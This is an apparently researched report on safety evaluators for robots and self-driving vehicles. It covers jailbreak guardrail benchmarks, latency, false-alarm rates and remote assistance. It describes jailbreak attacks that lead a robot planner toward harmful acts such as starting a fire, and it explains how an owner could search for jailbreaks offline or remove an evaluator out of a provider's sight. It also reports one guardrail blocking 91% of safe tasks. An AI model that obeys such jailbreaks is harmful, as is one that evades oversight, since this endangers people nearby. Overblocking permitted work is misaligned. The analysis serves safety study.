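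### Six guardrails in a simulated home

A jailbreak is an instruction written to trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well evaluators, which they call guardrails, protect a simulated household robot from jailbreaks. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, planned the robot's actions. The team gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, such as starting a fire, and altered the unsafe ones with five kinds of attack. Some attacks disguised the request or wrapped it in a made-up situation, and others used a program to search for wording that worked.

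Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacked tasks ended in harm. The team then added each of six guardrails:

- AgentSpec compares each action with hand-written rules.
- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are classifiers, models trained to label their input as safe or unsafe. Each can check the instruction or the finished plan, with or without a camera image.
- RoboGuard uses a language model to turn general safety rules into precise conditions for the current scene.
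- MADRA has several language models debate the instruction.
- RoboSafe has a large model reason about each action before the robot carries it out.

| Guardrail | Attacked tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | None | None |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | About 0 s |
| Llama Guard, instruction | 20.1% | 2.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Llama Guard, instruction and image | 28.6% | 1.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
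| Llama Guard, plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Llama Guard, plan and image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 19.7% | 18.1%* | 0.12–0.60 s |
| EMBGuard, plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 3.3%* | 7.6 s |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 5.7%* | 9.7 s |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

(The starred figures come from a second set of tests, in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, planned the robot's actions.)

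RoboSafe achieved by far the lowest harm rate by blocking almost everything. It intervened in 93% of the attacked tasks and 91% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A program that blocked 91% of tasks at random would have reduced harm to about 4%, lower than RoboSafe's 5.8%. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail. When DeepSeek did the planning, RoboSafe again intervened at similar rates, in 77% of attacked tasks and 75% of safe ones.

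Llama Guard was much better at distinguishing attacked tasks from safe ones. When it checked only the instruction, it blocked 60% of the attacked tasks and fewer than 3% of the safe ones. It did worse when it checked the plan, possibly because a plan lists separate actions, and an action such as picking up a knife looks more dangerous than the original request to make a salad.

MADRA provides the best evidence that slower deliberation helps. With GPT-4o planning, it allowed a third less harm than Llama Guard's check of the instruction, and it blocked few safe tasks. But with DeepSeek planning, 24.6% of attacked tasks ended in harm with MADRA, compared with 17.7% with Llama Guard. The program-generated attacks adapt to the planning model, so their wording differed between the two sets of tests, and this affected MADRA more than Llama Guard.

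Newer planning models may have a lower harm rate without a guardrail. In November 2026, Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with those in the table.

### Time per task and time per check

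The times in the last column of the table are averages for a whole task, not the delay that each guardrail would add to a control loop. This distinction makes little difference for the classifiers, because they check one instruction or one plan. RoboSafe runs before every action, so if a task had ten actions, its 22.8 seconds would be about 2.3 seconds per check. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, for this reasoning, and some of the time may come from calling the model repeatedly.

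AgentSpec's time of zero is rounded to the nearest hundredth of a second, so the true figure could be almost 5 ms, or nearly five cycles of a loop that sets torques 1,000 times a second. Like LabGuard's monitors, AgentSpec gets the state of every object from the simulator, so its time excludes camera delay and object recognition.

An "action" in these tests is something like opening a fridge, which a real robot's policy would turn into many small movements. Even the guardrails that check every action therefore belong with task planning, which runs about once a second or slower. The simulated home also doesn't change while the guardrail computes. For both reasons, the tests don't show that a classifier taking 0.12 seconds could stop an arm before it hit someone. A 20-second check could still be useful, since a robot could run one on an instruction before it started to move.

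The stage at which a guardrail runs can matter more than its speed. Llama Guard blocked instructions after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot needed for the whole task. When it checked plans instead, it blocked them after 30% to 88% of that time, because GPT-4o had to finish planning first. AgentSpec's checks are almost instant, but it intervened after 51% to 115% of that time, when the robot had already carried out part of the plan.

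### Why a picture made the classifiers worse

Giving the classifiers a camera image as well as text made them miss more attacks. Harm rose from 20% to 29% when Llama Guard checked the instruction and from 21% to 34% when it checked the plan. EMBGuard also got worse, and this happened with both planning models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images mostly showed ordinary rooms, which made malicious instructions seem more innocent.

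The classifiers also blocked fewer safe tasks when they had an image. With one, Llama Guard's check of the plan blocked 34% of attacked tasks, down from 56%, and 12% of safe tasks, down from 22%. Because it blocked fewer tasks of both kinds, a developer might recover some of the lost protection by lowering the threshold for an alarm.

In these attacks, the danger was in the words. But an instruction to pour from a bottle into a cup reads as harmless, and only a picture of the label can reveal that the bottle contains bleach. A robot could check the text and the picture separately and pause if either check raised an alarm. A harmless picture then couldn't outweigh a suspicious instruction, but the robot would have false alarms from both checks.

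### Finding the last moment to act

Accidents often happen without anyone giving a bad instruction. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on hospital injury reports. It includes 287 computer-generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. Five people marked the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented each injury, and the researchers then asked models to find the same moment. In a similar example from Google DeepMind, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

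Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the human answer. Some of the error reflects disagreement among the people, because the researchers kept any video whose human answers had a standard deviation below one second.

These figures overstate how often a robot would act in time. An answer half a second after the last chance to prevent the injury scores the same as one half a second before it. The models also answered questions about recorded clips, so their computing time didn't count. On a robot, a model that identified the right moment but took a second to respond would be a second late. A model that has the whole clip can also use the accident to work out when it became unavoidable, whereas a robot has to predict the accident.

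Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which the researchers call a latency gap. The three largest models identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on this task, but GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, scored only 5% lower. On judging whether an injury would be severe, GPT-5-mini scored 19% lower than GPT-5, and GPT-5-nano scored 17% lower. Size is therefore only a rough guide, and a developer has to test the particular model.

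Switching from text to video could reduce accuracy as much as switching to a smaller model. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. Tests that use written descriptions can therefore make an evaluator seem much more accurate than it would be with video from a robot's camera.

Models of every size followed a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, better when they had more time to reason in writing. But a small model that reasons at length may lose its speed advantage. Additional training doesn't slow a model's responses if it still gives short answers. A model trained on examples of safety reasoning outperformed all the large models tested, although it also wrote out its reasoning before answering. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of each gap may have changed.

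### A compact model beside a humanoid

*Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) measured speed and accuracy with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot sent images and questions to an edge server, which ran either Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) or Qwen2-VL (2 billion). The team sent the same questions to a copy of Llama 3.2 on NVIDIA's cloud service, which makes this one of the few direct measurements of an external API call from a robot.

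| Model and location | Average time to a complete answer | Accuracy on a benchmark of robot scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, cloud API | 1,685 ms | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2, edge server | 1,600 ms | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL, edge server | Less than half the API's time | 28% |

Moving the large model closer to the robot saved only 85 ms, or 5%, while switching to the small model saved more than 800 ms. The API's average time doesn't measure its tail latency.

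The small model, Qwen2-VL, correctly answered 77% of the 200 questions the researchers wrote about scenes in their laboratory. It was competitive with the larger model at detecting whether a person was present and at following instructions, but weaker on spatial relations and on how to move politely around people. A compact model might therefore be good enough to detect a person in the room but not to judge whether the person is about to step into the robot's path. Both models date from 2024, and newer compact models may do better.

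Developers could also keep the large model and ask it for a one-word verdict. Writing text took over 85% of its time on the edge server, so a single word might take less than 0.3 seconds. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test how accurate one-word verdicts would be.

### Google's reasoning model as a safety layer

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a vision-language model that plans a robot's tasks, tracks their progress and passes the movements to a separate VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's faster range, and developers use it through an API. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the safety scores from Google's launch in July 2026:

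| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |

ER 2 did better than both general-purpose models, even though it is built on a fast one. Its predecessor, only a few months older, did far worse than either of them. For a narrow skill such as noticing nearby people, the right training can evidently make up for a model being much smaller.

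*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This is a useful extra precaution, but it can't replace a local physical check. Utomo reports that the streaming version accepts at most one image a second. A person walking at 1.6 m a second could be 2.5 m away in one image and 0.9 m away in the next, before the model has started processing it. Google DeepMind's safety page, which predates ER 2, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

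Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 finds the moment an event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This error is separate from latency, although they link it to the "sub-second latency" that robots need. A robot that poured 30 ml a second and stopped 0.96 seconds late would put an extra 29 ml in the cup, and any delay in getting the answer would add more.

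The launch also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot's other programs. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These abilities matter for semantic checks because an evaluator that can ask for help does not have to guess. Google's launch posts give no scores for this benchmark and refer readers to a separate technical report.

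Google also has a VLA that runs on the robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) advises developers to add several layers of protection around it:

- an embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, for semantic safety
- low-level controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and limiting force
- safety functions specific to the robot's hardware

The first layer is necessary partly because a VLA produces only movements. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, points out that such a model can decline a task only by not acting. The benchmark counts a VLA as declining if its gripper stays within 3 cm of where it started and touches nothing. Someone watching a motionless arm couldn't tell whether the model had detected a hazard or failed to understand the instruction, whereas a reasoning model can explain the problem.

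Some of the robots that most need an on-device model can't easily follow this advice. Parada says Google built On-Device 2 for uses that can't depend on a network, but ER 2 is available only through an API. A robot without an internet connection would need a different reasoning model that is small enough to run on board, and would probably lose some judgement. If a robot has an intermittent connection, it could run the semantic check before starting a task and rely on local controllers while it moves.

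### How many false alarms a robot can afford

If an evaluator runs ten times a second and 0.1% of its checks raise a false alarm that stops the robot, the robot stops 36 times an hour. If someone needs ten seconds to inspect and restart it each time, the robot loses six minutes an hour.

By this standard, the best guardrails in the household tests have high false-alarm rates. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2.7% of safe instructions, which might be tolerable for a robot that gets 30 instructions a day. A check with the same false-alarm rate running on ten camera images a second would raise 972 false alarms an hour.

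A robot that runs ten safety checks a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so stopping unnecessarily no more than once a shift means at most one false alarm in 288,000 checks. Benchmarks are far too small to test this. When a test of $n$ independent cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so an evaluator with no false alarms on 300 safe tasks could still have a rate of 1%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 288,000 would take about 864,000 independent checks without a false alarm. The robot makes that many checks in 24 hours, but the test would take much longer because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and don't count as independent.

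Whether an evaluator is worth having also depends on what its alarms achieve. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on alarms is still better than ignoring them. In simplified notation, it is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,B}{C}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that would fail without an intervention, $d$ is the share of failures that the evaluator catches, $B$ is the benefit of catching one and $C$ is the cost of a false alarm. In their study, the benefit was the time saved by abandoning a doomed attempt early, and the cost was that of resetting the robot and trying again.

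For two capable VLAs in simulation, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would be worth acting on only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The real detectors were set to a target of 5%, and none was worth acting on, although most had looked good by the usual measures of accuracy and timing. Acting on an alarm often couldn't have saved the attempt anyway. The researchers restored one of the robots to saved moments in 66 failed attempts and tried either continuing or a scripted recovery. By their cautious estimate, only 34 of the failures included a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding.

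An injury is far worse than a wasted attempt, so more false alarms are acceptable in a safety evaluator. Suppose one task in 10,000 would injure someone, the evaluator catches 80% of these cases, and preventing an injury is worth 1,000 unnecessary stops. The formula then allows false stops in at most 8% of tasks, or about one in 12. But if a task takes ten minutes, the evaluator with 36 false alarms an hour stops the robot six times per task, which is 75 times the limit and would give operators good reason to switch it off.

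### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Designers can reduce false stops by ignoring an alarm until further checks confirm it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a detector that needs three consecutive scores above its threshold before it raises an alarm. For one of the policies it monitors, each score covers ten robot steps, so the two extra scores add 20 steps of delay, or 0.4 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

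The delay is longer if the evaluator sometimes misses a real danger, because each miss restarts the count. If it detects the danger in a share $s$ of checks and the robot needs $k$ alarms in a row, the average number of checks before it responds is

$$N = \frac{1-s^k}{(1-s)\,s^k}$$

The table applies this to the evaluator with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and ten checks a second. It assumes that errors are independent and excludes the time needed to compute each verdict.

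| Alarms needed in a row | Average time between false stops | Average delay if each check catches 90% of dangers | Average delay if each check catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 0.11 s | 0.17 s |
| 2 | 28 hours | 0.23 s | 0.44 s |
| 3 | About 3 years | 0.37 s | 0.91 s |

Requiring two alarms seems worthwhile for the more accurate evaluator, since it nearly eliminates false stops and adds about a tenth of a second. Requiring three from the less accurate evaluator adds almost three-quarters of a second, in which a person can walk 1.2 m. A small model that is fast but often wrong can therefore take longer to give a dependable alarm than a slower, more accurate one.

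But errors, like late answers, tend to cluster. If a coat on a hook looks like a person in one image, it will probably look like one in the next nine. If the 36 false alarms each hour came in four runs of nine, requiring three in a row would still leave four false stops an hour, not one every three years. A real danger, such as a child behind a chair, can also stay hidden for many images in a row, and repeating the check with the same camera won't help. Adding a second sensor that makes different mistakes, such as a laser scanner, helps more with both problems than repeating the check.

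The robot can also start responding before the alarm is confirmed. Suppose the hospital delivery robot brakes gently, at 1 m/s², after one alarm and makes a full stop only after three. If the next two checks don't confirm the danger, it has slowed from 1.5 to 1.3 m/s and speeds up again, losing about 0.03 seconds. Even 36 such false alarms an hour would delay it by only about a second in total. If the danger is real, the robot has been braking since the first alarm, so waiting for confirmation has used up none of its stopping distance. This works well for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but a humanoid carrying laundry downstairs might be safer if it finished its step before responding.

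## How do self-driving vehicles divide decisions between the vehicle and remote staff?

Robotaxis are driverless taxis. Their on-board computers handle everything that has to happen within a second, while remote staff help with some slower decisions. A staff member who confirms that it is safe to proceed acts as a remote evaluator, so robotaxis show how well remote checks work on a large scale.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, the staff can't watch them all, so a vehicle sends a request when it needs help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to "phone-a-friend".

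### What stays on board

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven American operators about their remote staff. All seven replied that on-board software does the driving, which includes detecting other road users, planning a path, steering, braking and avoiding collisions. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also requires that a truck stay safe if a remote assistant never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Aurora, 2026).

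Motional's letter describes a typical request, in which a vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends a remote agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. Since the agent's view is out of date by then, the on-board software checks the surroundings again and carries out the plan only if the path is clear.

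Waymo's remote assistants take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a vehicle's request, including the time they need to look at the scene. Waymo states in its letter that the on-board system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies.

The table combines the letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are network delays and don't include the time a person takes to respond.

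| Operator | What remote staff may do | Network delay, one way | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the road |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Vehicle moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
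| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not stated |
| Waymo | Advise, or in rare cases move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Vehicle finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst | Vehicle can pull over |

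None of the seven would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, because its vehicles got better at getting around them. These percentages show that the kind of help the vehicles need has changed, but not how much help they need overall.

### Following distance

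The gap to the car in front shows why collision avoidance can't wait for a remote answer. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, gives the smallest safe gap as

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{min}$. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

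Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 mph (26.8 m/s), with $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{min}$ = 5 m/s² and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it covers | Response in 0.1 s | Response in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Rear car's travel at its original speed before it responds | 2.7 m | 13.4 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ | Extra travel because it may be accelerating | 0.01 m | 0.25 m |
| $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{min}$ | Rear car's braking distance | 72.9 m | 77.3 m |
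| $v_f^2/2b_{max}$ | Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 44.9 m | 44.9 m |
| Safe gap | | 30.7 m | 46.0 m |

The slower response increases the gap by half, or 15.3 m. Multiplying the speed by the extra 0.4 seconds accounts for 10.7 m of that. Nearly all the rest is added braking distance, because a car that accelerates for longer has more speed to lose. If the rear car depended on a remote assistant who answered in three seconds, the gap would have to be about 152 m, and other drivers would constantly move into it.

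The assumptions about braking affect the gap even more than the 0.4 seconds. If the rear car were certain to brake at 7 m/s² or more, instead of 5, the gap at the faster response time would fall from 30.7 m to under 10 m.

### Advising a vehicle and driving it

In remote assistance, a person gives information or suggests a path, and the on-board software works out how to steer and brake. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers and brakes over the network, so both the person and the network are part of the vehicle's control loop.

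Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that reports using remote driving, and it does so as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving.

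Delay makes it difficult for people to drive remotely. Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove with different delays. Delays of about 300 ms made their driving worse. A simulator study of that size can't establish a safe limit for real traffic, but it suggests that ordinary network delays are a problem.

A remote driver sees the road late, and the driver's corrections also reach the vehicle late. Waymo's median delays would total 0.3 seconds for its US centres and 0.5 seconds for those abroad. At 30 mph a car travels 4.0 m in 0.3 seconds and 6.7 m in 0.5 seconds, and the driver's reaction time adds to that distance. Low speed limits make remote driving much less demanding, because in half a second a car travels only 2.2 m at Tesla's 10 mph limit and 45 cm at 2 mph.

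The same delays matter little when remote staff are only giving advice and the vehicle can wait safely for it. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, partly because their connection is slower. The round trip takes about 0.2 seconds longer than from the US, which adds little to an answer that already takes several seconds.

Advice can still be wrong when it arrives on time. The operators say their software will reject dangerous suggestions, but Markey's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. On-board sensors can establish whether a suggested path is clear, but judging whether the law permits the vehicle to take it requires interpreting the scene. If the vehicle requested help because its software couldn't make that judgment,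 the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong reply.

The line between advising and driving is also disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a single remote input can make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo vehicle waiting for help could count as temporarily dropping from Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver, to Level 2, which requires human supervision. The distinction could affect licensing and liability. Timing requirements depend mainly on whether a late answer would put the vehicle in danger or only keep it waiting.

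### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But some vehicles also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that they could proceed, and waited at the intersection for the answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and its vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some vehicles to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers slowed. Some vehicles stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts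 to park vehicles or call them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Some had other causes, such as traffic. Several accounts of the evening, including those of the city's transportation authority and the broadcaster KQED, count these stops as vehicles and report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number of Waymo vehicles in the area.

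Even with the smaller number, the effects on the street were serious. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

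Some robotaxis also blocked others. Staff may then have to free certain vehicles before others can move, which is difficult if they handle each request separately, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

### A fast network and a long queue

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog. Such a backlog can grow quickly. For example, if ten assistants each need 20 seconds per request, they can answer 30 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait ten minutes. The network accounts for about 0.3 seconds of that, so removing network delay would make almost no difference.

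Remote staffing planned for an ordinary day is not enough during a power cut, because hundreds of vehicles need the same help at once. Stopped vehicles probably also made the problem worse by causing congestion, which creates more situations in which vehicles need help.

Waymo's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. Even if all the crossings happened between noon and 5:55 pm and each one needed an answer, the average would be only about 20 requests a minute. Seventy assistants who took 20 seconds per request could answer 210 a minute. The peak may have been far above the average, few assistants may have had the training for this type of request, or each answer may have taken much longer than usual. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

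Failed connections may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo blames the volume of requests.

A watchdog that checks only the connection won't detect requests waiting in a queue for remote staff, just as it won't detect a stuck model. The vehicle therefore also needs a time limit for each answer and a safe action to take if the limit passes. In San Francisco, that action could have been to treat the intersection as a four-way stop without confirmation, or to cross it when clear and then park.

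Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every vehicle there the context to cross dark intersections with less help. One remote decision about a region can replace hundreds about individual intersections. The drawback is that remote staff check fewer crossings, a step Waymo had originally required "out of an abundance of caution". The company also added automatic alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but wouldn't say how many people they had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

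### When stopping is not enough

"Minimal-risk condition" is the vehicle industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The vehicle might pull into a parking space or onto the hard shoulder, or stop in its lane if nothing better is available. The on-board system has to be able to do this without remote help, because a lost connection may be the reason for stopping.

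"Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which can still be high. Suppose a robotaxi stops in its lane just beyond a bend on a 60 mph road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 92 m to stop. If the bend hides the robotaxi until the driver is 60 m away, the driver will hit it. Driving slowly to the next exit might be safer if the fault that made the robotaxi stop doesn't affect its steering or sensors.

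On a slow city street, a stopped vehicle is less likely to cause a crash but can block people who need to get through. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that in March 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get in and drive the Waymo out of the way. The vehicle's sensors may show that no collision is imminent, but they can't measure the harm to a patient several streets away.

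Moving a stopped vehicle may also depend on the people who are already overloaded. San Francisco's fire department told the March hearing that its crews couldn't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when crews got through, remote staff sometimes couldn't move the vehicle. During the power cut, Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and first responders moved two more.

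### What the rules require

After the power cut, experts called for rules on remote operation (Insurance Journal, 2025). California adopted the most detailed American rules on 28 April 2026. They set permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Operators must answer first responders within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close off an area electronically, operators must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes.

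Some of the rules took effect immediately and others in stages. The deadline for the 30-second requirement, which also appears in a 2024 state law, was 1 July 2026. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), operators must now report when their vehicles become immobilised. These reports should make events like the one in San Francisco easier to study.

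Rules elsewhere in the US are patchier. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that only Florida required remote operators to be in the country. Its later report found no federal standards for remote assistance, including for delay. The senator's office (2026) announced plans for a bill to create some.

Since 2021, German law has required an autonomous vehicle to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition if it loses its radio link to the person responsible for supervising it.

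A broader United Nations regulation, which will be No. 185, would require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Manufacturers would have to demonstrate this in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, because a formal notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, until the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In June 2026, UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force in about a month.

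A limit on network delay alone, such as the one Markey's office proposes, wouldn't have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, where vehicles waited minutes for an answer even though a message normally took a fraction of a second. California's 30-second limit comes closer to addressing the problem because it covers the whole wait for an answer, but it applies to calls from firefighters and police, not to requests from the vehicles. A similar limit for vehicles' requests would have to be met even when hundreds of them need help at once.

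## What oversight is lost when evaluation moves onto the machine, and can it be restored?

When robots send every safety check to a remote model, the provider can spot rare faults, notice misuse, correct the model for everyone at once and cut off a customer. An operator can recover most of this oversight with an on-device evaluator if its robots connect to a network now and then, though it will learn of problems later. Much less can be recovered when an owner keeps a robot offline or sets out to misuse it.

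### Faults that no single owner would notice

Waymo could count its vehicles' long stops during the San Francisco power cut because the vehicles report to the company. A provider that runs evaluations remotely can likewise record the image, verdict, time and model version for each request.

These records help most with rare faults. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves one dangerous action in every 100,000 checks, and each robot makes 200 checks a day. A fleet of 1,000 robots then makes two of these mistakes a day. After a few owners reported accidents, the provider could search its records and find that most of the mistakes involved the same brand of drain cleaner. The owner of a single robot would see the fault about once every 500 days and probably think it was a one-off. If the evaluators run offline, any evidence that still exists is spread across 1,000 separate machines.

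A provider can also correct a remote evaluator by replacing it on its own servers, and every robot's next request goes to the new version. But a robot that passed its safety tests on Friday may then depend on a different, untested model on Monday. A robot maker can insist on a fixed version, though corrections will then reach its robots more slowly. A local evaluator stays the same until somebody installs an update, so its test results still apply, but any faults also remain.

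### When the owner is the problem

People who try to jailbreak a model often need many attempts, which a program can automate, as in some of Wang and colleagues' tests. Against a remote evaluator, this kind of search produces hundreds of similar refused requests. The provider could notice them, even across several accounts, and close the accounts. Someone with their own copy of the evaluator can run the search without the provider seeing it, then use a successful jailbreak on any robot with the same version of the evaluator.

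An owner might also remove the evaluator. Manufacturers can make this harder by building robots that start only with approved software, but someone with the machine, the right tools and enough time may bypass this restriction. An on-device evaluator therefore protects people from accidents and from a stranger's instructions much better than it protects them from the robot's owner.

Remote evaluation has a similar weakness, because the owner could disconnect the robot from the evaluator and keep running it. The provider can stop a robot by withdrawing access only if the robot needs the provider for something else, such as its policy, or if its local software blocks actions the provider hasn't approved.

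### What local evaluation protects

A care robot that sends ten images a second for 16 hours a day sends 576,000 images of people's bedrooms and bathrooms. Encryption protects them on the way, but the provider ordinarily has to decrypt them before its model can judge them. After that, a hacker or a curious employee might get hold of them. With a local evaluator, the images need never leave the building. (A robot that sends one photograph of a label each time it picks up a bottle gives away far less, so the choice isn't only between everything and nothing.)

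A local evaluator also keeps working when a provider's service fails, and it removes a target for attackers, who could take over a central evaluator and make it approve dangerous actions across the whole fleet.

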